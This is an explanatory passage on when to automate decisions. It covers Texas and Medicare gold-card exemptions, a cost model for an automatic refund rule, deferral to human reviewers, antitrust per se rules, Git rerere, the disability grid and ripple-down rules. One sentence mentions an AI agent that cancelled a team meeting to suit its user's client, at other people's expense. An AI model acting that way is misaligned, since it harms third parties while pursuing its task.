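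The legislature amended the law in 2025. According to stakeholders cited in the Senate Research Center's analysis, the six-month window was too short for providers to reach the threshold. The Texas Legislature's current *Insurance Code* keeps the 90% threshold but extends the evaluation period to a full year. Insurers must now also count requests made to their affiliates and requests under plans that the law doesn't otherwise cover. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) notes that the amendment also wrote the five-service minimum into the statute.

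A longer window helps doctors with few requests reach the minimum, but it doesn't guarantee them a card. A doctor who makes four requests every six months has eight in a one-year window. All eight must be approved, because seven out of eight is 87.5%, which is too low. A doctor whose requests are approved 95% of the time would get all eight approved in 66% of years.

### How often the right doctors pass

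The chance of passing depends on a doctor's underlying approval rate and the number of requests. The calculation below assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently:

| Requests | Approvals needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 9 | 38% | 74% | 91% |
| 20 | 18 | 21% | 68% | 92% |
| 50 | 45 | 5% | 62% | 96% |

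Five requests are too few for the test to be reliable. It passes a third of the doctors whose true approval rate is 80%, well below the standard, and fails nearly a quarter of those whose true rate is 95%. By the method used for the refund desk, five approvals out of five are compatible with a refusal rate as high as 45%. A doctor would need 29 approvals with no refusals to show with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below 10%.

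The chance of passing rises and falls as requests accumulate because refusals come in whole numbers. With nine requests, a single refusal lowers the rate to 89%, below the required 90%, so all nine must succeed. A doctor with a true rate of 95% then passes only 63% of the time. A tenth request raises that chance to 91% because the rule now permits one refusal. For the same reason, a doctor with a true rate of 80% is slightly more likely to pass with ten requests than with five.

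The regulator's original minimum of 20 requests would have made exemption decisions more accurate, but far fewer doctors make that many requests for one service in six months. Lowering the minimum to five allowed more doctors to be considered, but with less reliable results. That can be sensible if an undeserved exemption does little harm before the insurer discovers and withdraws it.

Repeated evaluation has the same weakness as waiting for a streak. If a doctor with a true approval rate of 80% makes five requests a year, the chance of earning a gold card at least once in three years is about 70%. The doctor then keeps it until the insurer acts.

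A doctor's past record may also be a poor guide to what they will request once exempt, because they made the earlier requests knowing that someone would check them. Ravi Gupta, a Johns Hopkins physician who studies prior authorization, told The Hospitalist that exempt doctors might become "more indiscriminate" about what they recommend. Customers might likewise send the refund desk more doubtful claims once they learn that nobody reads them.

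### How Texas reviews and revokes an exemption

Once a doctor has a gold card, the insurer may continue it without an evaluation. To revoke it, the insurer must examine a random sample of five to 20 of the doctor's claims from the latest evaluation period and find that fewer than 90% met its criteria for medical necessity. A Texas-licensed doctor must make that judgment. If the gold card belongs to a physician, the reviewer must also work in the same or a similar specialty.

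Revocation can take effect only in January, at least a year after the end of the evaluation period behind the exemption. In an example from the Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions*, the period ended on June 30, 2025, and the first opportunity to revoke would be January 2027. An undeserved exemption can therefore last about a year and a half after the evaluation period ends.

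Sample size makes a large difference. If an insurer reviews five claims, a single failure justifies revocation, so a doctor with a true rate of 95% would lose the card 23% of the time. With 20 claims, the figure is about 8%. With 19, it is 25%, because two failures put the rate just below 90%, whereas two out of 20 leave it at exactly 90%. The law gives a range of sample sizes but does not specify who should benefit from the rounding.

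Doctors can appeal to an independent review organisation at the insurer's expense, without first using the insurer's own appeal process. They may ask the organisation to draw a second random sample of five to 20 claims, and it must then decide on both samples together. If one of the original five claims failed and the second sample contains 20, the doctor keeps the exemption as long as no more than one of those 20 fails. A doctor with a long-run pass rate of 95% would have a 74% chance of achieving this. The exemption stays in force during the appeal.

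Even if the insurer wins, it cannot refuse payment retroactively for treatments given under the exemption. While the exemption lasts, it may refuse payment only if the doctor deliberately misrepresented the treatment or failed to provide most of it. These protections let doctors rely on the gold card, but the insurer therefore pays for mistakes made before the review.

Since the 2025 amendment, doctors can also appeal when an insurer denies them an exemption in the first place. If the independent organisation disagrees with one of the refusals behind the denial, the refused request counts as approved. The appeal matters because the insurer makes the rulings, counts them, and decides whether the count is high enough.

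Insurers must now report every year on the exemptions they grant, deny and revoke. Under rules the Texas Department of Insurance proposed in 2026, the reports would include how many doctors are in each insurer's network, how many hold at least one exemption, and how many evaluations ended in approval or denial. These figures would help to show whether so few doctors have exemptions because they fail the 90% test or because they make too few requests to be eligible for it.

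### Medicare's exemptions: 80% or 90%?

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a related experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states in January 2026. Private technology companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for services the government considers prone to waste, such as certain spinal injections and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors who don't submit a request face a review before Medicare pays the claim. Doctors with an exemption can skip both the request and the review.

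Published accounts disagree about the approval rate required for a gold carding exemption. The American College of Radiology tells its members that providers at 80% or above should have received a notice. The American Podiatric Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026) puts the figure at 90%.

The ACR's 80% is correct for Washington state in 2026 but is not the national standard. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets a threshold of 90% on at least ten requests. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says the companies may lower the threshold but not raise it. Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, chose 80% for the first year. Its *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* (2026) says this gave providers time to get used to Medicare's requirements, and that the threshold will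 rise to 90% on January 1, 2027. West's *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6* reports that Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, requires 90% from the start.

Lowering the threshold from nine approvals in ten requests to eight helps doctors with weaker records most. A doctor with a true approval rate of 80% then passes 68% of the time instead of 38%. For a doctor with a true rate of 95%, the chance rises only from 91% to 99%.

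WISeR also uses broader conflict types than Texas. Texas evaluates each service separately, whereas CMS combines all WISeR services so that more providers reach ten requests. A doctor with nine approvals for spinal injections and one refusal for a nerve stimulator could therefore receive an exemption that covers both. Pooling makes the estimate of a doctor's overall approval rate more reliable, but it can hide a service for which the doctor's requests usually fail.

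Washington's list of exempt providers gives some idea of how much a longer record helps. Thirteen of the providers on it became exempt in July, after an evaluation of requests from January 5 to April 30. Another 53 became exempt in October, after Virtix extended the evaluation period to July 31. Some of those 53 may have learned to make better requests in the meantime, so the longer period may not account for the whole increase.

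An exemption lasts at least a year. During that time, the contractor can request records for at most ten claims, though CMS allows other reasonable checks if the contractor discloses them. If a claim was not medically necessary, Medicare takes back the payment, which Texas insurers cannot do on that ground alone. A provider who is losing the exemption must get at least 60 days' notice before the next quarter begins. Ten claims is a small sample for deciding whether a provider keeps the exemption. At a 90% threshold, a doctor with a true rate of 80% would pass the check 38% of the time.

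### When the reviewer is paid for refusals

An approval rate depends on the reviewer as well as the doctor. WISeR contractors earn money when they refuse a request and the refusal stands. The payment is 25% of the average amount Medicare spends when a patient receives the service, before adjustments for quality and for savings Medicare was already making. For a service that costs Medicare $2,000, the contractor could earn up to about $500.

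CMS does not pay for refusals of requests from exempt providers. A contractor that refuses more requests can therefore earn more now and keep more doctors below the threshold, so that it can also earn money from their future requests. But exempting a reliable doctor saves the contractor the cost of reviewing requests it would nearly always approve. Virtix also chose to start at 80% when it could have required 90%, which doesn't fit the idea that contractors simply try to avoid exemptions.

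CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The contractor is paid nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or appeal overturns, and it pays for the review of every resubmission.

Resubmission can also raise a doctor's recorded approval rate, because Virtix counts only the last decision on each request. Suppose the contractor approves 80% of a doctor's requests at first, and the doctor gets three-quarters of the refusals reversed. The recorded rate is then 95%, and the chance of passing a 90% threshold with ten requests rises from 38% to 91%. This is fair if the first request only lacked a document. But it rewards persistence, and Gupta points out that large medical groups have more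 staff to handle prior authorization than small practices do.

Some signs suggest that the refusals need scrutiny. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026) describes a March 2026 letter in which CMS told Virtix that provider complaints included "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance. CMS sent letters to four contractors, but they do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. The National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that reviewers in Texas approved only 62% of requests at first review, compared with a national average of 92% in traditional Medicare, but it gives no source for either figure. If a doctor's final approval rate were also 62%, a doctor with ten requests would have about a 6% chance of passing.

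A gap between approval rates of 62% and 92% would not prove that payment caused the extra refusals. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so even impartial reviewers would be expected to approve fewer requests. Doctors were also new to the paperwork, which could have lowered approvals. To separate these explanations, CMS could have a random sample of the same requests reviewed by clinicians whose pay does not depend on the answer and who don't know what the contractor decided. If they approved many requests the contractor had refused, the approval rates used for exemptions would be too low. Collecting more of the contractor's own rulings would only measure those rates more precisely.

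## Comparing the cost of judging each case with the cost of a rule

The refund desk's manager expects automatic refunds to be wrong in about 1.7% of claims, and has calculated an upper bound of 5%. To decide whether the shop should write the rule, the manager also needs to estimate what each ruling and each mistake costs. An error rate of 5% may be acceptable if rulings are slow and mistakes are cheap, while 1.7% may be far too high if mistakes are expensive.

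### What the rule saves each month

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| N | Cases a month | 120 |
| h | Cost of one ruling, including delay | £4 |
| e | The rule's extra error rate, compared with the arbiter's | 1.7% or 5% |
| L | Cost of one error | £40 |
| a | Share of automatic decisions that staff audit | 10% |
| m | Monthly upkeep | £100 |
| B | Cost of building the rule | £1,500 |

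Every claim that the rule decides saves the shop h. In exchange, the shop bears an average of eL in extra errors. Audits add ah per claim, if auditing a claim costs as much as ruling on it. Therefore:

monthly gain = N(h − eL − ah) − m

payback time in months = B / monthly gain

At an extra error rate of 1.7% (two in 120), errors cost 67p per claim and audits cost 40p. That leaves £2.93 of the original £4, or £352 across 120 claims. After upkeep, the shop gains £252 a month and recovers its £1,500 in six months. If the extra error rate is 5%, errors cost £2 per claim, so the shop gains only £92 a month and takes 16 months to recover the £1,500.

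These inputs are guesses about an invented shop, and the result depends heavily on some of them. At £20 an hour, 40 seconds of an arbiter's time costs 22p, so most of the £4 cost of a ruling must come from delay, such as customers writing again to ask where their money is. If a ruling cost £1, the rule would lose £72 a month. The £40 is much more than the refund itself, about £6, because it assumes that a customer who gets an undeserved refund will come back for several more.

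The arbiters also make mistakes, so e counts only the rule's extra errors. A rule that pays every claim differs from the arbiters only when they refuse one. If both of February's refusals were right, the rule would have made two extra errors. If one was wrong, the rule would have made one error and avoided one of theirs, so e would be zero.

A rule therefore looks better when arbiters are careless. If they approve everything without reading it, e is zero and the rule saves the whole cost of reviewing. The saving is real, but the shop might do better to fix the review, an option the formula doesn't include.

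### How frequency and severity interact

The cost of an error changes the result more than anything else here:

| Cost of an error | Monthly gain if e is 1.7% | Monthly gain if e is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | £252 | £92 |
| £100 | £132 | −£268 |
| £400 | −£468 | −£2,068 |

A high number of cases helps justify a rule only if the rule saves money on each one. If each error costs £40 and the error rate is 1.7%, the shop needs 35 claims a month to cover the rule's upkeep, and 77 to recover the cost of building it within a year. If each error costs £400, the shop loses about £3 on each automatic decision, so more claims would increase the loss.

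Severe errors also increase the amount of evidence the shop needs. The rule covers its monthly costs as long as e stays below

(h − ah − m/N) / L

This is 6.9% when an error costs £40, which is above the upper bound of 5%. When an error costs £400, it is 0.7%. Even if arbiters never refused a claim, the manager would need more than 430 rulings, or nearly four months' worth, to show an exception rate that low.

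An average can also conceal a rare but very expensive error. Suppose 99 wrong refunds in 100 cost £40 and the hundredth costs £5,000, because it tips off an organised group of fraudsters. The average cost of an error is then about £90, and the monthly gain at a 1.7% error rate drops from £252 to £153. The shop makes 24 wrong refunds a year at that rate, so it would make a £5,000 error about once every four years, and a log covering a few months will probably contain none.

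### When it pays to wait for more rulings

Suppose a wrong refund costs £100, and the manager thinks error rates of 1.7% and 5% are equally likely. The rule would be useful for two years. If the shop builds it now and the lower rate is correct, the shop ends up £1,668 ahead. If the higher rate is correct, the shop loses £2,036, even if it notices and withdraws the rule after two months. On average, the shop loses £184 by building now.

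The manager could instead wait two months and build the rule only if the new rulings indicate the lower rate. If they always indicated the true rate, the shop would gain £1,404 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of £702. Waiting gives up two months of savings if the rate is the lower one, but avoids the whole loss if it is not.

Those two months would bring 240 rulings, with about four exceptions at the lower rate or 12 at the higher, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. If the rule were already live, the shop would learn only a tenth as fast, because audits would cover just 24 claims in the same period, with 0.4 or 1.2 expected exceptions.

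Waiting is worthwhile only if new evidence could change the decision. If a wrong refund costs £40, the rule pays for itself within two years at either error rate, so the manager would build it in both cases. Each month of delay costs between £92 and £252.

Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, apply this reasoning to legislation by treating a law as an investment whose cost the legislature cannot recover if the law turns out badly. Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of legal rules, write that the model favours delay when the cost of making the rule is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising, and its immediate benefits are small.

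If a rule takes ten minutes to add to a configuration file, dropping it later wastes almost no work, so there is less reason to delay adding it. But the shop still cannot recover refunds the rule wrongly paid.

### Mistakes that someone else pays for

So far, L has included only the shop's own losses. Suppose a second rule would refuse claims for missing parcels that the courier has marked as delivered. A wrong refusal saves the shop the price of a refund and costs it roughly the same in complaints and lost business, so L is zero for the shop. The error rate then no longer affects the result, and with 120 such claims a month the shop gains £332 from the rule whether it is wrong 5% of the time or 50%.

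But if the shop also counts the losses of wrongly refused customers, at £80 each for the parcel and the time spent arguing, the rule loses £148 a month at an error rate of 5%.

This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a manager who works from the shop's accounts leaves out the customers' losses because the accounts don't record them. The agent that cancelled a team meeting to make room for a client also saved its own user some trouble by inconveniencing other people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically, left recipients to disprove them. Before trusting a favourable result, an organisation should ask who each error harms and include at least a rough estimate of their losses in L.

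### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

The shop doesn't have to choose between automating every claim and automating none. If a program can estimate the chance of error in each case, it can decide the safe ones and refer the rest. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best way to do this for pattern-recognition systems that may "reject" an input, meaning that they decline to classify it. If p is the chance that the automatic answer is wrong, the system should decide the case itself only when the expected cost of an error is less than the cost of a review:

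pL < h, or p < h/L

For the refund desk, h/L is 10%, or 9% if the shop also has to pay for audits. In February, arbiters refused two of the six claims from repeat claimants, so refunding such a claim automatically has an expected error cost of about £13, compared with £4 for a ruling. If the shop refers those six claims to arbiters and the rule decides the other 114 without error, the monthly gain rises from £252 to £310. Six claims are weak evidence, but reviewing six a month costs only £24.

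Reviews can also cost more than the errors they prevent. When there are only two possible answers, a program that picks the likelier one is wrong at most half the time. If an error costs £7, the program's expected cost is at most £3.50 per case, so the shop should never pay £4 for a ruling.

Chow also shows how to calculate the system's error rate from the number of referrals at each threshold, without checking the system's answers. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 10% to 9% sends 20 more cases to a person. Each had a 9% to 10% chance of going wrong, so the change prevents about two errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold.

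This comparison depends on the program's error estimates being right. If it estimates a 2% chance of error for a group of claims that go wrong 15% of the time, the shop will automate them at an expected cost of £6 each to avoid a £4 review. Nobody is likely to notice, because people don't review claims with a low estimated chance of error. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) presents two algorithms that learn an uncertainty score from data and proves that they would find the right score with unlimited data, but a desk with two exceptions a month would have very little.

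Chow's rule charges a fixed price for a referral. Newer research on "learning to defer" takes into account that the person may also be wrong, and more often in some cases than in others. If r is the arbiter's chance of error in a particular case, the program should ask only when

(p − r)L > h

If the rule would get a claim wrong 15% of the time, the expected error cost is £6, so Chow's rule would refer the claim to an arbiter. But if arbiters get such claims wrong 10% of the time, asking one reduces the expected error cost by only £2. That is less than the £4 it costs to ask, so the shop should let the automatic rule decide. The difference p − r is e from the monthly model, calculated for a single case.

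To learn when to defer, a program needs examples with both the arbiter's answer and the right one, but a log of rulings contains only the arbiter's answer. If the shop treats every ruling as correct, r is zero by definition, and the program will send people cases that they decide no better than it does. The shop would need a second, more careful review of some claims to find out where its arbiters make mistakes.

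### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers face the same choice when they decide how precisely to write a law. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. A rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, settles it in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive.

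A rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because somebody has to study the question before any case arises. A standard costs more each time a court applies it and each time a driver or a lawyer tries to predict the court's decision. Rules therefore suit conduct that occurs often, since the legislature studies the question once and the savings recur with every case. When conduct is rare and varied, it makes more sense to wait and examine only the cases that occur.

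In the refund model, B is the cost of creating the rule and h is the cost of applying a standard. Kaplow also considers how the law affects the people who have to follow it. They are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires, so a clear rule can improve behaviour before any case reaches court. At the refund desk, a clear rule could instead worsen behaviour, because customers could write their claims to match it.

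Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice between a simple law and a complex one. A rule can contain exceptions, which can reduce the problem critics often complain about, that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. "Pay every late-delivery claim except a customer's third in a year" is still a rule, and it may make finer distinctions than an arbiter who has 40 seconds to decide.

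Courts can also turn a standard into a rule gradually, by following their own earlier decisions. They work out what the rule should be from cases they had to decide anyway, whereas Kaplow's legislature must pay to study the question in advance. US courts have done this in antitrust law for more than a century.

### Flat prohibitions in antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every agreement "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 courts have read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They usually examine the industry and the agreement's purpose and effects. Lawyers call this approach the rule of reason, although in Kaplow's terms it is a standard. For a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, courts skip the examination and apply a flat prohibition, known as a per se rule.

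The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972) concerned Topco, a cooperative of grocery chains that sold products under a shared brand. Topco gave its members territories, most of them exclusive, in which to sell the brand. A trial court found that the brand's help in competing with national chains far outweighed the loss of competition among members. The Supreme Court ruled against Topco anyway, calling it "irrelevant" whether a full inquiry would have favoured the cooperative. It explained that courts flatly prohibit a kind of agreement only after considerable experience with it, and that agreements between competitors to divide up territory were a classic example of the kind prohibited.

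Justice Blackmun thought the result would help the biggest chains get bigger, but he went along with it because he considered the prohibition too firmly established to oppose. Chief Justice Burger dissented, arguing that the Court had never before applied it to restraints like these. The disagreement is about which cases count as the same type of conflict. The Court had decades of experience with competitors dividing territory, but much less with small chains doing so for a brand they had created together. Its closest precedent, about mattress makers who shared the Sealy brand, had also involved price-fixing.

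The majority in *Topco* also doubted that judges could weigh a loss of competition in one part of the economy against a gain in another. This doubt strengthens the case for a flat rule, because e, the rule's extra error rate, counts only the errors that an arbiter would have avoided. If judges would often get the full inquiry wrong, e is lower.

Ten years later, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted more openly that such rules produce some wrong results. Two doctors' organisations had set maximum fees for insured patients. The larger had about 1,750 members, some 70% of the practitioners in its county. The organisations argued that the limits had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. The Court assumed their version of the disputed facts was correct and still held the agreements illegal, by four votes to three.

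The majority wrote that flat rules condemn some agreements that might have proved reasonable after a full inquiry. It accepted this because flat rules give businesses certainty and make litigation cheaper. Quoting one of the court's earlier decisions, it added that the exceptions are "not sufficiently common or important" to justify the expense of finding them. The refund desk comparison weighs the same three quantities: how common the errors are (e), how much they matter (L), and what it costs to look for them (h).

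The doctors also objected that courts had little experience of antitrust cases in health care. The Court replied that it needed experience with a type of agreement before adopting a flat prohibition, but not with every industry the prohibition later covered. Requiring a new justification for each industry would cancel the savings from having a rule. It would also have shown whether doctors' fee limits worked differently from other price-fixing, but the Court was willing to leave that unknown.

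### Why the Supreme Court dropped a 96-year-old rule

In 1911, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Dr. Miles Medical Company, a manufacturer that had made its dealers agree to minimum resale prices. Later courts treated the decision as a flat ban on such agreements. The ban lasted until the Court decided *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007).

Leegin made belts and other accessories and refused to supply shops that sold them below its suggested prices. It stopped selling to a women's clothing store in Texas that had discounted the whole line by 20%, and the store sued. Because minimum-price agreements were then prohibited whatever their justification, the trial court excluded the testimony of Leegin's economic expert, and the store won a judgment of nearly $4 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment 5–4 and held that courts must examine such agreements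 case by case.

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion argued that many of the banned agreements could be useful. A shop that trains its staff and demonstrates products can lose customers to a discounter that spends nothing on service, and may then stop providing that service. A minimum price protects the service and can also persuade shops to stock an unknown brand. The opinion called the savings from a flat rule "only part of the equation", because banning beneficial agreements has costs of its own.

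Some of those costs never reached a court, so a count of wrongly decided lawsuits would miss them. Manufacturers could legally announce prices and refuse to supply discounters, as long as they made no agreement. To stay within the law, some would discuss prices with dealers only through lawyers, or drop longstanding dealers over minor violations without asking for an explanation.

The majority also criticized the rule's origins. The 1911 Court had little experience with antitrust law. It relied on an old doctrine about restricting the resale of property, citing a treatise from 1628, and paid little attention to why a manufacturer might want minimum prices. By the standard in *Topco*, it had adopted a flat prohibition too early. The Court had also dropped flat bans on two related practices. The ban on limiting where dealers could sell had lasted ten years, and the ban on maximum resale prices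 had lasted 29.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, agreed that minimum prices sometimes help consumers, but said courts could "not very easily" pick out those cases. It can be hard to tell whether a manufacturer wanted the minimum price or powerful retailers demanded it, and arguments about market power require long contests between experts. He thought a rule would be crude, but that judging each case would be expensive and lead judges and juries to make many mistakes, some of which would let harmful agreements stand.

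He also saw no new reason for a change. The economic arguments were decades old, and Congress had heard them in 1975, when it repealed laws that had let states permit minimum prices. Discount retailers had also built their businesses on the prohibition. The refund model leaves out the costs that withdrawing a rule imposes on people who have made plans around it.

Breyer estimated that if all such agreements were legal, an average family of four would pay roughly $750 to $1,000 more a year. He combined an older estimate that minimum prices had covered up to 10% of consumer purchases with an older Justice Department finding that they raised prices by 19% to 27%. Some estimates of coverage were as low as 4%, which would reduce the total to between $300 and $400. The decision also left courts free to strike down harmful agreements, so the real effect should be smaller. As the majority pointed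 out, a higher price may also pay for better service. Still, the estimate shows how large L might be when a court wrongly allows an agreement.

The majority has the better argument about the rule's origins in 1911, but a rule with poor origins can still be worth keeping if the alternative is worse. The majority offers little on that point. It lists some warning signs, such as many manufacturers in an industry using minimum prices at once, and expects courts to develop workable presumptions with experience. Breyer said he might, at most, accept an exception for new entrants to a market, who are fairly easy to identify. That exception would have captured one of the clearest benefits of minimum prices while keeping most of the savings from having a rule, much as the refund desk can refer repeat claimants and automate the rest.

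Courts learned little about whether the prohibition was right in the 96 years they enforced it, because they had no reason to examine the effects of agreements they were going to condemn anyway. The price comparison Breyer relied on was possible only because Congress had partly suspended the prohibition. In the years before 1975, 36 states allowed minimum prices and 14 did not.

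## The forms an automatic rule can take

Once the refund desk's manager has decided to automate most late-delivery claims, somebody has to put the rule in a form that a program can apply. The form affects how many claims the rule covers and how easily staff can correct it. From narrowest to broadest, the desk could choose among these:

| Form | What the desk would store | Which new claims it would decide |
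|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | One claim and its ruling | Claims with the same details |
| Table | A result for each combination of account age, delay and past claims | Claims that fit a completed row |
| Rule with exceptions | "Pay", plus an exception for each correction | Every late-delivery claim |
| Trained classifier | A model fitted to thousands of past rulings | Any claim with a clear enough score |
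| Instruction to an AI agent | A sentence such as "Refuse a third claim in one year" | Any claim the agent takes the sentence to cover |

### Stored answers: Git's recorded resolutions

Git, which software teams use to track versions of their code, has a feature called rerere, short for "reuse recorded resolution". It records how a person resolved a merge conflict and applies the same resolution when that conflict recurs. Conflicts often recur for programmers who merge unfinished work as a test, discard the result and merge again weeks later.

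A tutorial on Git's website uses a file that prints "hello world". A programmer changes "hello" to "hola" on one branch, or separate line of development, and "world" to "mundo" on another. Both edits alter the same line, so Git can't merge them and saves a copy of the conflict. The programmer changes the line to "hola mundo" and commits it, and Git saves that too. When the programmer undoes the merge and combines the branches again, Git automatically writes "hola mundo" into the file.

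To recognise a conflict, Git removes the branch names and sorts the competing versions, so it doesn't matter which branch the programmer merged into which. It then applies SHA-1, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint:

conflict ID = SHA-1(version 1, version 2)

If a stored conflict has the same ID as the new one, Git tries to apply the old resolution to the new file and keeps the result only if the two merge cleanly.

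This test can be too strict because one ID covers all the conflicts in a file, so a new conflict at the bottom changes the ID and prevents Git from reusing the answer to an old one at the top. It can also be too loose, because the ID leaves out the original line that both programmers changed. Git's technical documentation justifies the omission by treating a resolution as a declaration that the chosen line is the best one compatible with what both branches were meant to do.

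The original line, before either branch changed it, can be a clue to what the programmers wanted. Suppose one branch sets a time limit to 10 seconds and the other sets it to 60. If the limit used to be 90 seconds, both programmers wanted it shorter, and 10 might satisfy them both. If it used to be 5 seconds, both wanted it longer, and 60 might be the better choice. Git gives these two conflicts the same ID, so it would reuse the answer from one for the other.

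Git also records mistakes. If the programmer had typed "hola mondo", Git would insert the misspelling at every later merge with the same conflict. In *git*, a short note for programmers, Hartherz recommends running `git rerere forget hello.rb` when the conflict next appears, which deletes the stored resolution. The file still contains the wrong line, so the programmer then runs `git checkout -m hello.rb` to restore the conflict and resolves it again. Neither command repairs earlier versions of the project that already contain the misspelling.

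Two defaults limit the damage. According to Git's manual, rerere changes the working file but leaves the programmer to check the result and approve it with `git add`. Git also deletes resolutions older than 60 days during routine cleaning.

A stored answer takes no effort to write, but it saves work only if the same case recurs. Cases do recur in code merges and on online platforms, which match copies of banned images against a bank of earlier decisions. They would almost never recur at the refund desk, where no two claims share a customer, an order and a date. To reuse an answer there, staff would have to tell the program which details to ignore, which would mean defining conflict types again.

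### Tables with an exit: the US disability grid

A table uses only a few traits, so one answer can cover thousands of people. To receive US Social Security disability benefits, a person must be unable to do their old job or any other job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, given their age, education and work experience. Before 1978, an expert on occupations usually testified at each hearing about whether such jobs existed. Critics said the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government replaced most of this testimony with a table, which lawyers call the grid.

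The grid combines physical ability, age, education and work experience, each divided into defined categories. Physical ability, for example, runs from sedentary to very heavy work. One row, Rule 202.10, covers people who can do light work, are "closely approaching advanced age", have a limited education but can read and communicate in English, and have done only unskilled work. Under this rule, enough jobs exist for them, so they are not disabled.

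A judge at the agency applied the grid to Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a back condition, and refused her benefits. An appeals court overturned the refusal because the government hadn't named specific jobs she could do. In *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and upheld the grid. The Court reasoned that deciding what a claimant can do requires evidence about that person, but what jobs exist is the same question for everyone, so the government could answer it once instead of at every hearing. People filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, and more than 250,000 of them needed a hearing.

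The government could write the grid without finding a consistent pattern in the experts' testimony, because it could study the job market directly. An organisation whose arbiters disagree can also write a rule if it has a way to find the right answer other than counting their rulings.

The grid allows exceptions for claimants it doesn't fit. A judge may use a row only if it describes the claimant accurately. The judge must also consider limitations that the grid leaves out, and must not apply the age categories mechanically in borderline cases.

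Campbell's case shows how a table can fail even when the judge reads it correctly. Light work can involve lifting up to 20 pounds. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work", while another reported that she could lift no more than 10 pounds. The judge rejected the second report as "without basis". Campbell said at the hearing that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, but the judge did not ask how much she could lift. If he had found her unable to do light work, the table would have classified her as disabled.

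Campbell applied again and received benefits from January 1981. That decision took into account emotional problems, which the grid does not include and the first judge had not explored. Justice Brennan joined the Court's opinion but criticised the hearing, noting that judges have a duty to ask about such limitations. Campbell had no lawyer and limited English, so she was unlikely to work out on her own how to show that the grid should not decide her case.

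Changing the grid requires amending a federal regulation, but the refund desk's manager could change a row in a minute. The desk's harder problem is the size of its table, because each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows. The manager could fill in only the rows supported by enough rulings and send every other claim to an arbiter.

### Rules with exceptions: ripple-down rules

Instead of listing every combination in advance, staff can start with a general answer and add exceptions as they find mistakes. Ripple-down rules, a method that grew out of medical laboratory work in Sydney, let an expert do this without a programmer. In the simplest version, the rules form a tree:

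1. The program starts with a default rule that fits every case.
2. If the case meets a rule's condition, the program notes the rule's answer and tries the exceptions to that rule. If not, it tries the next alternative at the same level.
3. When it has nothing left to try, it gives the answer of the last rule whose condition the case met.
4. If an expert disagrees, the expert picks a feature that the new case has and that the case stored with the mistaken rule lacks. The program adds a rule with that feature where the search ended, and stores the new case with it.

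Suppose the refund desk asks an arbiter by default, and its first rule is to pay small late-delivery claims from old accounts. The program stores that rule with claim A, from a customer who ordered a book and was making their first claim that year. Claim B then arrives from a customer who ordered headphones and is making their third claim that year. Under the rule, claim B would be paid, but the arbiter refuses it and gives "third or later claim this year" as the reason. That reason is true of B and false of A, so the program accepts it as an exception to the rule.

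Claim C is another customer's fourth that year, but it comes in a week when the courier is on strike. The program refuses it under the new exception. The arbiter overrules the program and adds an exception to the exception, which is to pay if there was a strike. A fifth claim in a week without a strike meets the first rule and its exception but not the strike rule, so the program refuses it.

Each correction affects only cases that reach the same point in the tree, so it can't disturb unrelated rules. In *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Preston, Compton and colleagues give an example from blood tests for the hormone TSH. A laboratory may define a high result as anything above 6. If a rule gives the wrong comment on a borderline result of 6.5, the expert can write an exception for results between 6 and 8 without changing the definition of "high".

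The check against stored cases can still accept a bad rule. The arbiter could have distinguished claim B from claim A by choosing "ordered headphones", and the program would have accepted that too. It would then have refused refunds to everyone who bought headphones until somebody noticed. A version by Preston and colleagues compares a new rule with every stored case it could affect, not just one. For each case, the expert must either add conditions that exclude it or decide that the new answer suits it too. Preston and colleagues report that experts usually reach a precise enough rule after seeing two or three stored cases.

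### What the rules cost to maintain

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* contains unusually long maintenance records. The first system in routine use, PEIRS, added comments to laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, about 200 before the system went live and the rest afterward. PEIRS ended because the hospital bought a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

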